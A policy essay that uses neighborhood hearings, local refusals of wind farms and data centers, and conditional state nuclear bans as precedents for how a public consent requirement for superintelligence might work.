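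Two cases from the Massachusetts study show how neighbors influence projects. In 2016 a developer asked Cambridge for permission to turn an abandoned warehouse into four homes. Neighbors complained about density and parking, and some said nearby houses were sinking. Board members asked for a parking analysis and an engineering study. Three months later the developer returned with both studies and a new plan for three homes, each with twice as many parking spaces. In Worcester, a much poorer city, neighbors objected to 36 condominiums. The developer cut the number to 24, found the neighbors just as opposed, and withdrew.

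Einstein and colleagues chose these cases because their minutes were unusually full and the two cities seemed unlikely to give in to objectors, so the cases don't show how often objectors win. Mayors seem to recognize the pattern, since 60 percent of the 115 in one survey said that a small group with strong views influenced housing development more than majority opinion did.

### What a mile of highway came to cost

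Public participation can also make a project more expensive without stopping it. Brooks and Liscow report in *Can America Reduce Highway Spending?* that a new mile of interstate highway cost about $8.75 million between 1956 and 1969 and about $25 million by the 1980s, in 2016 dollars. Interstates suit this comparison because federal standards kept them fairly uniform for decades.

Brooks and Liscow (2023), in *Infrastructure Costs*, tried to explain the increase. It remained after they allowed for differences in terrain and population, so states leaving the hardest miles until last was not the whole explanation. Wages and the price of materials hardly rose faster than inflation, and land was a small and shrinking share of the cost. States seem to have built more noise walls, ramps and elevated sections per mile, and more bends around things that people wanted to keep.

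Brooks and Liscow explain the increase partly by Americans becoming richer. Richer people may want quieter and less destructive roads, or may be better at getting them. Brooks and Liscow calculate that rising incomes and home values account statistically for about half of the increase. They also point to "citizen voice", their term for the social movements, laws and court rulings that gave people more power over government decisions from the late 1960s. These include NEPA and a 1971 Supreme Court decision that made it easier to challenge agencies in court.

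The main example is Interstate 696 in suburban Detroit. Builders finished one section in the 1960s with little resistance. A later section, which would divide a largely Jewish community, cost three times as much. After decades of opposition and lawsuits, the state agreed to hire a rabbi as a consultant, build the whole section below ground level, and cover parts of it with three 700-foot plazas.

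The statistical evidence that citizen voice raised interstate costs is weaker than the story suggests. To measure citizen voice, Brooks and Liscow counted court cases in each state that contained the phrase "land use", most of which presumably had nothing to do with interstates. *Infrastructure Costs* (2021), an earlier draft of their paper, attributes 38 percent of the cost increase to the growth in these cases in one passage and about a quarter in another. Incomes and home values alone explain 53 percent, and adding the court cases raises the total to 65 percent, so the cases may contribute only about 12 points that rising wealth doesn't already explain. Their other main evidence is that richer states did not spend significantly more per mile before 1970 but did afterwards. That fits the idea that new laws gave wealthy residents a way to get what they wanted. It is hard to reconcile with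 the claim that wealth explains half the increase, which assumes that income already affected costs before 1970, and Brooks and Liscow acknowledge that the two methods disagree.

They call their case for citizen voice speculative, and they don't conclude that the money was wasted. A noise wall is worth a lot to the people behind it. If earlier highways were cheap because the government ignored the damage they did, the price of later ones was closer to the true cost. But the federal government paid most of the bill, so a state could satisfy its residents largely at other people's expense, and neither the state nor its residents had much reason to ask whether a plaza was worth the price.

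### What hearings are good for

Residents of Rondo and Overtown could not have won a statewide vote to stop the interstates through their neighborhoods, because most voters lived elsewhere and would use the roads. A majority vote gives a driver who would save five minutes the same weight as a family who would lose their home. A hearing at least lets that family explain what they would lose.

Residents also know things that officials don't. A woman in Newburyport told the board that a street already flooded and that nobody had studied the effect on the houses there. Almost 15 percent of the comments against housing mentioned flooding, and many described water in specific basements and yards. An engineer in Andover criticized a developer's traffic and stormwater figures in detail. A board can check such claims, and they are useful even if the person making them is wealthy and only wants to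 stop the project.

Einstein and colleagues don't want to abolish hearings. They doubt that the older, developer-dominated system would do much better at producing affordable homes, and they note that board members may be no more representative than the speakers. They also cite research on other subjects in which neighborhood meetings brought in more disadvantaged people. Hearings can help boards discover problems but can be a poor measure of what the public wants, and boards get into trouble when they treat the number of angry speakers as a vote.

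### Who would come to a hearing on superintelligence

The housing pattern might not carry over to superintelligence, because the harms and benefits would be distributed differently. The people who lose from a new apartment block are few and live nearby. If superintelligence escaped human control, everyone would lose, and a risk shared by everyone gives each person little reason to spend an evening at a hearing. The largest immediate gains would go to a handful of companies. Sahn pointed out in the interview that comments on proposed federal rules come mainly from the large corporations the rules would regulate, because they have the money and expertise. An open hearing on superintelligence could therefore favor its developers, unlike most housing hearings.

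Organized opponents would come too, including campaign groups and unions in threatened occupations. It is hard to predict which side would dominate. Some of the people with the most to gain would again be absent, such as those who will one day have a disease that superintelligence might have cured. The people who would live with the consequences in fifty years could not attend either. No procedure can ask them directly, so somebody would have to speak for them.

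A national poll avoids much of this by choosing whom to ask. The Future of Life Institute published one with its Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025. It had surveyed 2,000 American adults, and 64 percent thought that superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. Only 5 percent favored the status quo, which the institute described as fast, unregulated development. With a random sample of that size, chance would move the 64 percent by only about two points either way. (Most commercial polls rely on panels of volunteers and then adjust the results, so the real uncertainty is larger.)

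The 64 percent is good evidence that most Americans did not want companies to rush. It is much weaker evidence of how they would vote on lifting a ban, because it combines people who would accept superintelligence once it was safe, and so might vote yes after a convincing safety finding, with people who never would. The wording also makes agreement likely, since few people would want to build something before anyone knew it was safe, and the institute was campaigning for the policy it asked about.

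Other surveys suggest that the majority doesn't depend on the institute's wording. In 2023 the Sentience Institute, which studies attitudes to digital minds, found that 63 percent of American adults favored banning smarter-than-human AI. In the same survey, about one in five said that some AI systems were already sentient, a belief few researchers shared. Pew Research Center found in 2025 that just under half of American adults had heard or read a lot about AI of any kind. All these surveys predate the mathematical results of autumn 2026, which may have changed what people think AI can do.

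People will also give pollsters opinions on things they know nothing about. In an experiment published in 1980, George Bishop and colleagues asked people in the Cincinnati area about the Public Affairs Act of 1975, a law that did not exist, and about a third gave a view. Wording can matter as much as knowledge. Donald Rugg reported in 1941 that 62 percent of Americans would not "allow" public speeches against democracy but only 46 percent would "forbid" them. Later experiments have usually found a gap in the same direction, though its size varies. A consent ballot could ask whether to allow superintelligence or whether to go on forbidding it. A hesitant voter who answers no would be voting to keep the ban under the first wording but to end it under the second.

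### Drawing names by lot

A panel drawn by lot is meant to represent the public as a poll does, while also giving its members time to learn. The organizers invite people at random, choose a group that resembles the population, and pay them to attend. The members hear from experts on different sides and question them before giving their views. At a housing hearing, by contrast, speakers usually arrive with their minds made up, speak for a few minutes, and leave.

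Learning can change opinions a great deal. In the late 1990s, electric utilities in Texas brought together random samples of their customers for a weekend of briefings and discussion about where their power should come from. On average, the share willing to pay more for renewable energy rose from about 52 to 84 percent. Ordinary polls might therefore have underestimated support among informed customers. The change also means whoever writes the briefings has a lot of influence, and experts disagree about far more basic questions on superintelligence than on wind power.

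Self-selection returns when people decide whether to accept the invitation. Climate Assembly UK, which met in 2020, wrote to 30,000 households, and only about 1,700 people volunteered. From these, the organizers chose 110 who matched the population on age, sex, ethnicity, education, where they lived and how worried they were about climate change. The last criterion matters because, at the Massachusetts hearings, the right mix of ages and sexes would not have produced the right mix of opinions. A panel on superintelligence would need a similar check on its members' views before they begin. Even a perfectly random group of 110 has a margin of error of about nine points, so a vote of 55 percent to 45 couldn't establish what a majority of the country would decide.

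People also choose whether to vote in a referendum, but elections are less skewed than hearings. Non-Hispanic white people were overrepresented by 16 percentage points among Martin and Venugopal's speakers, compared with about four points among American voters in 2020 and seven in 2022. The comparison is rough, because the speakers are measured against registered voters and the voters against all adult citizens.

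Readers can judge whether a consent procedure would hear a representative public only if the draft requirement specifies who is eligible, how the organizers choose or recruit them, and how many of those invited must take part. The draft should also settle who writes the question and require a test of different wordings before anyone votes. Hearings could still be useful for collecting evidence, as long as the official who declares the result is barred from counting speakers as votes.

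## Local refusal of wind farms, solar farms and data centers

A lopsided hearing matters most when the officials holding it answer only to the neighbors. Most American wind farms, solar farms and data centers need permission from a town or county, though many of the people they would benefit live elsewhere. In 37 states, local authorities can set the standards for where wind and solar projects may go, according to the Regulatory Assistance Project, which advises governments on energy policy.

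### Which places oppose wind farms

In polls, more than 80 percent of Americans have typically supported expanding wind power. In *Prevalence and predictors of wind energy opposition in North America* (2023), Stokes, Franzblau and colleagues measured opposition to particular wind farms by searching almost 36,000 newspaper articles about 1,184 American and 231 Canadian projects from 2000 to 2016. They counted a project as opposed only if at least three articles described protests, lawsuits, attempts to change the law or hostile letters to the editor. By that test, 17 percent of American projects and 18 percent of Canadian projects faced opposition. The American rate rose from 13 percent in the first half of the period to 19 percent in the second. The American rates are probably too low, because the data leave out many projects that developers abandoned early.

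The protests were usually small. The median American protest had 23 people, though a few large ones raised the average to 99. These figures don't measure how many of the neighbors who stayed home agreed with the protesters.

In the United States, areas where wind projects met opposition were on average 89 percent white and 6 percent Hispanic, compared with 81 and 13 percent in areas with unopposed projects. Stokes and colleagues call this "energy privilege" because delaying a wind farm lets fossil fuel plants run longer, often in poorer places with fewer white residents. Inside Climate News' *Is Race a Major Factor Behind Opposition to Wind Farms?* reported that experts disagreed about how much the result means. The data can't show whether Hispanic residents minded turbines less or had less time and money to fight them. Wealth made no clear difference in the United States, where incomes were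 almost the same in both groups, but richer areas of Canada were more likely to object.

### What local refusals cost

The Sabin Center for Climate Change Law at Columbia University tracks restrictions on renewable energy facilities in the United States. Webb and Norman (2026), in *Opposition to Renewable Energy Facilities in the United States*, counted at least 888 restrictions by the end of 2025, along with 567 projects that had met significant local opposition. Local governments had adopted 865 of the restrictions, according to the Sabin Center's *Widespread Local Opposition, Often Driven by Misinformation*. The total is much higher than the previous year's, partly because the researchers got better at finding old restrictions. Developers canceled about 40 percent of the contested projects, but the center warns that opposition may not have been the only reason.

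Developers put much of the blame for cancelled projects on local government. *Survey of Utility-Scale Wind and Solar Developers Report* (Nilson, Hoen and Rand, 2024) is a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory study based on answers from 123 people at 62 companies. Respondents estimated that at least 30 percent of their companies' siting applications over five years had ended in cancellation. The causes they picked most often were local ordinances or zoning, grid connection and community opposition. They estimated that opposition caused an average delay of about 11 months for solar projects and 14 for wind. Only a fifth of the people invited took part, and developers may be more willing to blame local opposition than their own poor planning.

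About six in ten of the solar developers agreed that they were unlikely to attempt a project where they expected substantial opposition. A county can therefore keep solar farms out without refusing one. The new federal limits on environmental lawsuits don't affect these local decisions.

British records are more useful for estimating the cost because they include the projects that planners rejected. Jarvis, in *The Economic Costs of NIMBYism*, studied about 4,000 wind and solar proposals made since 1990. Local authorities approved 37 percent of wind projects at the first decision, while national officials approved 67 percent. This gap overstates the effect of local control because national officials decide on the largest projects, including many offshore. After adjusting for size, location and other differences, Jarvis found that a national decision raised a wind project's chance of approval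 by about 14 percentage points. For solar farms, which bother people less, the level of government made almost no difference.

Jarvis estimates that a visible wind farm lowered the prices of houses within four kilometers by 8 to 10 percent. Planners gave a lot of weight to these losses, especially in wealthy areas, and much less to the wider benefits of the electricity. The wind and solar projects that Britain built will cost £142 billion over their lifetimes. Jarvis calculates that choosing better among the proposals within each local area would have saved 18 percent, or about £26 billion, for the same amount of renewable energy, and that choosing across the whole country would have saved 26 percent. Approving every project whose total benefits exceeded its costs would have added 55 percent more capacity. Planners had refused most of the worthwhile projects that were never built.

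These are estimates of what an ideal planner who had Jarvis's figures could have done. They depend on the value placed on cutting carbon emissions, and they leave out some local effects, such as harm to wildlife. Part of the saving would come from rejecting poor projects that planners approved. Even so, a 55 percent shortfall is too large to be the result of unreasonable opposition in only a few villages.

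### Ten districts and ten wind farms

This result can occur even when everyone judges their own interests correctly. Suppose a region has ten districts, with a wind farm proposed for each. Each wind farm would bring every district $3 million in cheaper, cleaner power and cost its host district $12 million in noise and spoiled views. If all ten were built, each district would gain $30 million and lose $12 million, a net gain of $18 million.

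But a district deciding only on its own wind farm compares a $3 million benefit with a $12 million cost and refuses. If all ten districts do the same, none of them gains anything. A district can't fix this alone, because approving its own wind farm while the others refuse would leave it $9 million worse off.

A regional council could approve all ten wind farms as a package, or its majority could put them all in one district with little political influence. In the second case, nine districts would gain $30 million each and the tenth would lose $90 million. The region gains $180 million either way, so counting only the wind farms would not show the difference.

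Michael Hankinson and Asya Magazinnik found both effects in California housing. A 2001 state law made it easier to sue cities where citywide elections kept minority candidates off the council, and more than 100 cities switched to electing one member per district. Civil rights groups had too few lawyers to sue every suitable city at once, so the order in which cities switched was partly random. *The Supply-Equity Trade-Off* compares 60 of these cities before and after the switch. District elections cut permits for multifamily housing by an estimated 55 percent, which would take a typical city from 46 homes a year to about 21. The estimate is imprecise, with a margin of error from an 82 percent fall to a 10 percent rise. The evidence is firmer for segregated cities and for those where one group had dominated the council, where permits fell by an estimated 71 to 74 percent.

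The same people lived in these cities before and after the switch, so differences between populations can't easily explain the fall. Hankinson and Magazinnik think council members began deferring to whoever represented the neighborhood where the building would go, and expected the same favor in return. Each member would then have an effective veto over building in their own area, although the rules gave each only one vote. Hankinson and Magazinnik take this explanation from earlier research and did not observe the bargaining.

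Hankinson and Magazinnik also read the minutes of more than 2,000 meetings in six cities, three of which had switched from citywide to district elections. Under citywide elections, the neighborhoods with the most minority residents had 36 percent more new homes approved than the whitest ones, and after the switch that gap disappeared. *Where Do We Put Unwanted Things*, on the Journal of Politics blog, shows that new housing in Escondido shifted from minority neighborhoods downtown to the whiter areas around them. Local vetoes reduced the supply of housing, but they also stopped the majority from putting most of it in neighborhoods where residents couldn't object. Hankinson and Magazinnik suggest keeping the districts and having the state require each city to allow a certain amount of housing.

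Another solution is to pay the hosts. In the example, a host loses $9 million on its own wind farm while the other nine districts gain a total of $27 million, so every district would be better off if each of the nine paid the host a little over $1 million. Jarvis found that a simple scheme could compensate most affected British households, often at a manageable cost. In an interview with Resources for the Future, he suggested lower energy bills for people living nearby. But most of the developers Nilson and colleagues surveyed thought bill discounts were barely feasible or not feasible at all.

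### When a state takes the decision

Some states have taken away their counties' power to refuse projects. Illinois stopped counties from banning wind and solar farms in 2023 and limited how strict their rules could be. Since late 2024, developers of large projects in Michigan have been able to go to the state's utility regulator when local rules are stricter than the state's. The Sabin Center sees signs that new restrictions are slowing, particularly in states such as Michigan, though a year or so is a short time to judge by. Courts have generally upheld such laws where the legislature made its intention clear, according to *NOT IN MY BACKYARD* (2026), an article by the law firm Jenner & Block.

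Three-quarters of the solar developers in the Berkeley survey thought a state was more likely than a local government to approve a large project. They also expected the state process to cost more, and they were more likely to think that local control brought a community greater benefits, which a county can bargain for when it has the power to refuse a project.

Moving a decision to a higher level of government can get more built, but only for as long as voters put up with it. In 2009 Ontario's Liberal government passed a law that removed municipalities' power to block wind farms. Opposition continued, and Stokes and colleagues found it at 37 percent of the province's projects, about twice the Canadian average. The Liberals lost votes near the turbines, and in 2018 a new government repealed the law and gave municipalities their power back.

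### Data centers

AI data centers now face the same local politics as wind farms, and opposition to them has grown much faster. The research firm Data Center Watch first counted $18 billion in projects blocked and $46 billion delayed over two years (*$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*). In its *Q1 2026* (2026), it counted at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, blocked or delayed in just three months. Fortune (2026) reported that the number of active opposition groups had risen from 396 at the end of 2025 to 833.

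These totals include both canceled and delayed projects. *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) gives a narrower count by the firm Relae, which found that community pushback stopped 16 projects in the third quarter of 2026, up from seven a year earlier. Local governments formally denied seven of the 16 and ended four others with zoning bans, and developers withdrew the remaining five. Planned investment in the 16 projects came to about $64 billion.

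Many places have gone further and paused data centers in general. Local governments adopted more than 300 bans and moratoria between 2023 and June 2026, most of them in 2026 (Chang (2026), in *Local backlash led to more than 300 US data center bans*). In California alone, at least 26 resolutions, moratoria or bans were passed or proposed between June and October (Ortiz (2026), in *California cities pull the plug on data centers*). New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, launched the first statewide moratorium on new hyperscale data centers, the largest kind. As of August, other states were wary of following (Aton (2026), in *Coming to a county near you*). In Congress, Sanders' moratorium bill was still a proposal in November, when several leading House Democrats called for a national pause.

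Despite their number, the moratoria have had little effect on construction. The research firm SemiAnalysis checked the projects one by one and expected local moratoria to delay only three, according to Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*. Those three would use about 2.3 of the 21 gigawatts planned in areas with a moratorium. The industry expected to bring 38 gigawatts online in 2027. Most moratoria did not apply to a project's site, permit or timeline. For example, a pause might cover a town but not the land just outside it, or expire before the developer needed a permit.

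SemiAnalysis's audit of moratoria left out a statewide pause in Texas. It also doesn't cover projects that a council refused individually, so it is compatible with Relae's count. Some moratoria had no pending projects to delay. Boise adopted one in November 2026 with no applications for a very large data center, and Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) describes governments across the country acting before any developer arrives. Such moratoria may still deter later developers, whom the audit would miss.

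Voters have opposed data centers even more strongly than councils have. By the day after the November 2026 elections, they had decided 47 local ballot measures on data centers and chosen tighter control in 46 (Greenwood (2026), in *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash*). Memphis's council, by contrast, split 6–6 on an 18-month moratorium and then passed a 135-day one by 7 votes to 5. The ballot results suggest that opposition extends beyond a few retired homeowners with time to attend meetings. But measures usually reach the ballot where opponents are already organized, so the 47 places aren't representative of the whole country.

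Residents' objections are mostly ordinary. The Memphis proposal lists electricity and water demand, backup generators, noise, traffic and air quality. Elsewhere people worry about property values and the loss of green space. Many expect to pay for new power lines through their bills, and one resident, Lorraine McAvoy, said of such costs, "It doesn't go to the developer." Even Pethokoukis, a strong critic of the movement, thinks neighbors' complaints are mainly about power, land and water. He argues that professional activists, by contrast, use data centers as a convenient way to attack AI itself.

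### The people who want the service

The blogger Andy Masley objects to treating these local votes as democracy at its best. In *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?*, he distinguishes "pluralist" democracy, in which people with very different values share power without forcing one way of life on each other, from "homogenizing" democracy, which imposes the majority's values on everyone. He gives the example of a town that is 80 percent Catholic and 10 percent Muslim, where the Muslims would probably never get permission for a mosque if residents could vote on everything built there.

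Masley sees the same danger in the claim that nobody is asking for data centers. About a quarter of Americans say they use chatbots every day, and their demand is one reason companies are building them. He argues that half the public shouldn't be able to abolish a product it hates if another quarter likes it. He thinks data centers burden their neighbors no more than other industries do, and suspects that some opponents exaggerate the harm because they dislike the people who use AI.

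Residents can answer that they are refusing a large industrial building, and that people remain free to use chatbots. Unlike a mosque, a data center can need a new substation. A US federal statute of 2000 also limits how far zoning can restrict places of worship, and no such law protects data centers. This reply is strong where a data center would do real harm locally. It is weaker for a council that bans data centers because its members think AI is worthless, since what people elsewhere ask a chatbot doesn't harm the town. One of Masley's readers raised a more basic objection, that most people don't share his idea of democracy. The reader wrote that someone who wants to ban fast food wouldn't think it undemocratic to do so by majority vote.

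Masley's argument doesn't apply to superintelligence, and he doesn't claim it does. He compares extreme risks from AI to a neighbor owning nuclear weapons, and says people have a right to democratic control over both. A superintelligence that escaped human control would harm even people who never wanted it, whereas a Catholic loses nothing when a Muslim prays. Someone who thinks that risk is negligible will see a ban on superintelligence as another majority imposing its tastes, so the disagreement is about how large the danger is.

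### Refusing a building and refusing a technology

The 46 local victories are poor evidence of how the country would vote on superintelligence. A resident who votes against a data center gives up almost nothing, because the chatbot they use can run on computers in another state. Refusing the technology would mean giving up its benefits as well, and a voter might well decide differently. Some of those who voted against a data center may want more AI, run from somewhere else. In other towns, people who are frightened of AI may welcome a data center for the taxes it pays.

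The effect of a refusal depends partly on what the project needs. Wind farms need windy sites, and the best ones are limited. Jarvis's results suggest that British refusals pushed some investment to more expensive places and prevented some of it altogether. Data centers have more choice, since they mainly need land, power and a fast connection. In August 2025 Tucson's city council voted unanimously against annexing the site of a large data center called Project Blue. The developer went ahead on the same land, which lay outside the city limits, but changed the cooling system to use much less water, so the refusal did gain something for the desert city.

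Nobody seems to have tracked a large group of refused data centers to see how many were built elsewhere. Local refusals hadn't stopped the industry by late 2026, with 38 gigawatts due in a single year. Each refusal leaves developers fewer places to build, and a statewide pause is harder to get around than a town's. Developers who avoid opposition will tend to build where people are poor, badly organized or in need of the tax revenue.

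For superintelligence, local consent could fail in the opposite direction, by approving harmful projects. If each project in the ten districts earned its host $12 million but cost every district, including the host, $3 million in added danger, each district would gain $9 million by approving its own project. All ten would approve, and each would end up $18 million worse off, having collected $12 million and suffered $30 million of harm. Even if nine refused, a company would need only one willing host. Giving each community a veto over data centers, as Sanders' bill would, could therefore block many harmless projects and still fail to stop one that endangered everyone.

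A national rule on superintelligence would stop a developer refused in one county from moving to the next, but the developer could still move to another country. The rule could also accidentally bring back the local veto. If consent required a majority in every state as well as nationally, Wyoming, with less than 0.2 percent of the US population, could refuse for everyone else. Anyone judging a draft rule should check whether one place can refuse for all and whether refusal only moves the activity elsewhere.

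## Nuclear bans that last until a condition is met

Since the 1970s, several American states have barred new nuclear reactors until some condition is met, most often that the country has a permanent way to dispose of nuclear waste. These laws are the closest precedent for the Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a ban "not lifted before" its conditions are met. Oregon's law is the most similar because it also pairs a technical condition with a public one, though it requires a statewide vote and the Statement asks only for "strong public buy-in". No state has ever found that its waste condition was met, and the states that dropped their bans repealed or rewrote them.

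The waste is mainly spent fuel, which stays dangerously radioactive for many thousands of years. The federal government is responsible for disposing of it, and a federal agency, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), licenses both reactors and waste sites.

### Four laws

California's legislature passed its ban in June 1976, days before a public vote on a stricter measure, which failed. The text, reproduced in LegalFix's *Section 25524.2* (2019), forbids new reactors until the state's Energy Commission finds that there is a "demonstrated technology or means for the disposal of high-level nuclear waste" and that the responsible federal agency has approved it. The disposal site doesn't have to exist when the commission makes this finding. The commission reports its finding to the legislature, and either house can reject it within 100 legislative days. If the commission reaffirms the finding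 after a rejection, only a new statute can block it.

The ban is carefully drafted. It names the body that decides, sets a deadline for objectors, and lets officials process applications while it is in force, so a company could begin building soon after a favorable finding. But the approval has to come from the United States, so a working waste site in another country wouldn't be enough.

Oregon's voters adopted Measure 7 in November 1980 by 53.2 percent to 46.8, according to Ballotpedia's *Oregon Measure 7, Voter Approval for Nuclear Waste Facilities Initiative (1980)*. The Energy Facility Siting Council, whose members the governor appoints, can propose to allow a new nuclear plant only after finding that "an adequate repository" for the plant's waste has a federal license to operate (Counsel Stack's *Oregon § 469.595* (2026) gives the current text). This condition is stricter than California's,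 which a federally approved technology could satisfy. Oregon's voters then approve or reject each proposed plant "at the next available statewide general election", in the wording of Justia's *Section 469.597* (2013). Those elections are held in November of even years, so a proposal made in December 2026 would wait 23 months.

Measure 7 also bars the state's utility regulator from approving loans for a new plant before the council has made its finding. The Oregon Attorney General's *Opinion No. 81-59* (1981) concluded that this restriction doesn't apply to plants in other states. Opponents had warned voters that the measure would cause new plants to be built across the border in Washington.

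Massachusetts voters passed a similar law in 1982 with 67.5 percent in favor, according to *Urging Senator Barrett To Protect Mass Voters’ Right to Decide*, a petition to keep the law. A new plant needs a statewide vote, and the legislature must also certify findings on matters such as the site, safety and waste disposal, according to the law firm Mintz (2025). Maine also requires a statewide vote, after its Public Utilities Commission makes a finding about federal approval of waste disposal.

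| State | Technical condition | Who decides that it is met | Statewide vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Federally approved disposal technology | Energy Commission, subject to the legislature | No |
| Oregon | Federally licensed repository | Energy Facility Siting Council | Yes, on each plant |
| Massachusetts | Adequate site, safety, technology and waste disposal | Legislature | Yes, on each plant |
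| Maine | Federally approved disposal technology and a facility to use it | Public Utilities Commission | Yes, on each plant |

None of the three states with a voting rule has ever held the vote. In Oregon, the vote can't happen until the council finds that a technical condition has been met, and that condition remains unmet. These laws therefore provide no evidence of how people vote on a feared technology after an official body has declared its main problem solved. Voters would face that situation if a consent requirement for superintelligence followed Oregon's model.

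These laws give economic reasons partly because federal law reserves nuclear safety to the federal government. Two federal judges ruled against California's ban in 1979 and 1980. The Supreme Court upheld it in 1983, in a case brought by Pacific Gas and Electric, because it accepted that the state's purpose was economic: a reactor with nowhere to send its waste might have to close, leaving customers with the bill. Many supporters were surely thinking of safety too, but the justices declined to look for hidden motives. Oregon's law similarly states that residents might have to pay for a repository if the federal government failed to provide one (Counsel Stack's *Oregon § 469.593* (2026)).

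### Yucca Mountain

California's condition looked achievable in 1976, when federal officials were planning to open a first repository by 1985. In the Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982, Congress set out the procedure, charged nuclear utilities a fee to pay for disposal, and promised that the government would start taking their waste in 1998. The act called for two repositories, which most people understood to mean one in the West and one in the East.

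In 1986 the Department of Energy named three finalists for the first site, in Nevada, Texas and Washington State, and indefinitely postponed the search in the East. Oregon objected because the Washington site, Hanford, is on the Columbia River upstream of Oregon. A 1987 Oregon law, OregonLaws' *ORS 469.585* (2017), required state officials to "use all legal means necessary" to suspend the selection process until the department followed the act. Oregon then had one law forbidding reactors until a repository opened and another opposing how the government was choosing its site. The two laws are consistent if the selection process was flawed, as it was according to the findings in OregonLaws' *ORS 469.584*. But they show that a state can want a repository to exist and still resist having it nearby.

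Congress ended the contest in December 1987 by telling the department to study only Yucca Mountain, in the Nevada desert. The speaker of the House came from Texas and the majority leader from Washington State, while Nevada had four members of Congress and no commercial reactors. Nevadans called the amendment the "Screw Nevada bill". Congress offered the state $10 million a year, rising to $20 million once waste arrived, to give up its right to object, but the state refused.

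That right was legally weak. When President George W. Bush recommended the site in 2002, Nevada's governor, Kenny Guinn, formally vetoed it, and Congress overrode the veto by simple majorities within a few months. But Nevada also denied the project water rights, sued repeatedly and prepared more than 200 objections to the license application that the department filed in 2008. By then Nevada's Harry Reid was majority leader of the Senate. The Obama administration tried to withdraw the application in 2010, and Congress stopped funding the project the following year.

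The NRC's staff finished their safety review in 2015, after a court ordered them to continue. They found that the design met most of the technical requirements, but that the department lacked the necessary land and water rights. The experts were much closer to agreement than the politicians. Even a working Yucca Mountain might not have met Oregon's condition. Congress had capped it at 70,000 metric tons until a second repository opened, and the country already has more waste than that. The siting council would have had to decide whether a full repository was "adequate" for a new plant.

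The federal government still had no permanent site for nuclear waste in September 2026, when *Why California Is Reconsidering Its Decision to Shun Nuclear Power* (Penn, 2026) described the state's debate. Utilities have won more than $10 billion in damages, paid by taxpayers, because the government broke its promise to take their waste. The money comes from a standing federal fund for court judgments, so the payments don't reduce the Department of Energy's budget.

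### How the bans ended

The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026), which supports new reactors, counts 14 states that adopted restrictions and says almost half have removed them in the past decade. Wisconsin was first, in 2016, followed by Kentucky in 2017, Montana in 2021 and West Virginia in 2022. Illinois's governor vetoed a full repeal in 2023 but agreed to a partial one later that year (Morgan Lewis' *US States Continue to Generate Nuclear Legislation* (2025)). The rest of the state's ban ended at the start of 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *NJ Opens Door to Nuclear, as NY Lawmakers Weigh Hitting Pause*.

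New Jersey replaced its waste condition with one that companies could meet. Its old law required a federally approved method of disposal. Since April 2026 the state's environment commissioner has been able to approve a plant if its waste storage is safe and complies with NRC rules (American Nuclear Society, *New Jersey moves on from de facto nuclear moratorium*, 2026). Operating reactors already store their waste under NRC rules. Kentucky made much the same change from disposal to storage in 2017.

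Montana's repeal is more troubling for anyone drafting a consent rule. The state's voters decided in 1978 that no nuclear plant could be built without their approval, and in 2021 the legislature removed that requirement without asking them. Massachusetts may do the same. In February 2026 its House passed an energy bill that would repeal the 1982 law. Diane Turco, who directs the antinuclear group Cape Downwinders, asked how the government dared "to repeal that law rather than follow it" (CAI's *Repeal of 1982 nuclear law gaining traction on Beacon Hill* (2026)). The Senate voted to keep the law, and the two chambers began negotiating. On November 24, Wolman's *‘We’re at a sensitive moment’* (2026) reported that negotiators had warned the talks could fall apart. They have until January 5, according to Canary Media's *Time is running out for Massachusetts’ big energy affordability bill*.

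Oregon legislators have been more careful to involve the public. *Open Government Impact Statement* (Johnson, 2025) explains that a 2025 bill would have repealed both conditions in Measure 7, but only if voters agreed. A 2023 bill would have done the same. Neither succeeded. This approach respects the original vote, but if voters approved reactors in general, they would lose their say over each one.

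In early December 2026 eight states had long-standing bans or approval requirements: California, Hawaii, Maine, Massachusetts, Minnesota, Oregon, Rhode Island and Vermont. World Nuclear News' *Three US states pave way for new nuclear* takes that list from the industry's trade association and adds partial limits in Connecticut and New York. Rhode Island and Vermont require only the legislature's approval. Some of the eight were reconsidering. California's legislature passed a bill in August to study partly lifting the state's ban, and Minnesota's legislature approved $500,000 in May to study new reactors (American Nuclear Society's *Nebraska, Minnesota assess potential nuclear construction*). A New York state senator, by contrast, was planning to propose a two-year moratorium.

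States lifted their bans because they wanted electricity and lower carbon emissions, even though the waste still had no permanent disposal site. A conditional ban can therefore last for decades without its condition being met, then disappear within a single legislative session once enough politicians want what it forbids. The same could happen to a consent requirement for superintelligence if Congress could repeal it by ordinary statute and superintelligence became valuable enough.

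### Whether the bans stopped any reactors

California's ban probably stopped one project, the Sundesert plant that San Diego Gas & Electric was planning near the Arizona border. In January 1978 the Energy Commission concluded that no demonstrated waste disposal technology existed. The legislature declined to exempt the plant, and the company gave up that spring. Critics had also questioned whether the region needed the power, so Sundesert might have failed anyway.

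Elsewhere the laws mostly came too late to matter. Boston Edison canceled the last reactor planned in Massachusetts in 1981, a year before the state's voters chose to require their approval for new ones. Across the country, utilities canceled every reactor ordered between 1974 and the end of the century. Construction costs had risen sharply, interest rates were high, demand for electricity was growing more slowly than expected, and the Three Mile Island accident of 1979 led to stricter rules.

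Unlike Oregon, Washington State had no ban. A public power agency there started five reactors in the 1970s but finished only one. In 1983 it defaulted on $2.25 billion of bonds for two of the others, then the largest municipal default in American history. The warning that Measure 7 would push reactors into Washington proved wrong, because hardly anyone could afford to build them there either. Oregon's law may have saved its residents money in this case.

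The more recent record outside the ban states is similar. Two new reactors at Georgia's Vogtle plant began operating in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late and at more than twice the originally estimated cost. South Carolina's utilities abandoned two reactors in 2017 after spending about $9 billion. NuScale, which has its roots at Oregon State University, planned its first small reactors in Idaho but canceled them in 2023 when costs rose and too few utilities signed up. Wisconsin and Kentucky lifted their bans about a decade ago, and neither has a new reactor in operation.

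High costs have even closed existing reactors that needed no new permission. Three plants in Michigan, Pennsylvania and Iowa shut before their licenses expired, largely because their power was too expensive, according to an ABC News story summarized in nuclear-news' *US reviving shuttered nuclear plants to meet growing demand, power data centers* (2026). The Department of Energy is now lending up to $4.4 billion to restart them, mainly because data centers need the electricity.

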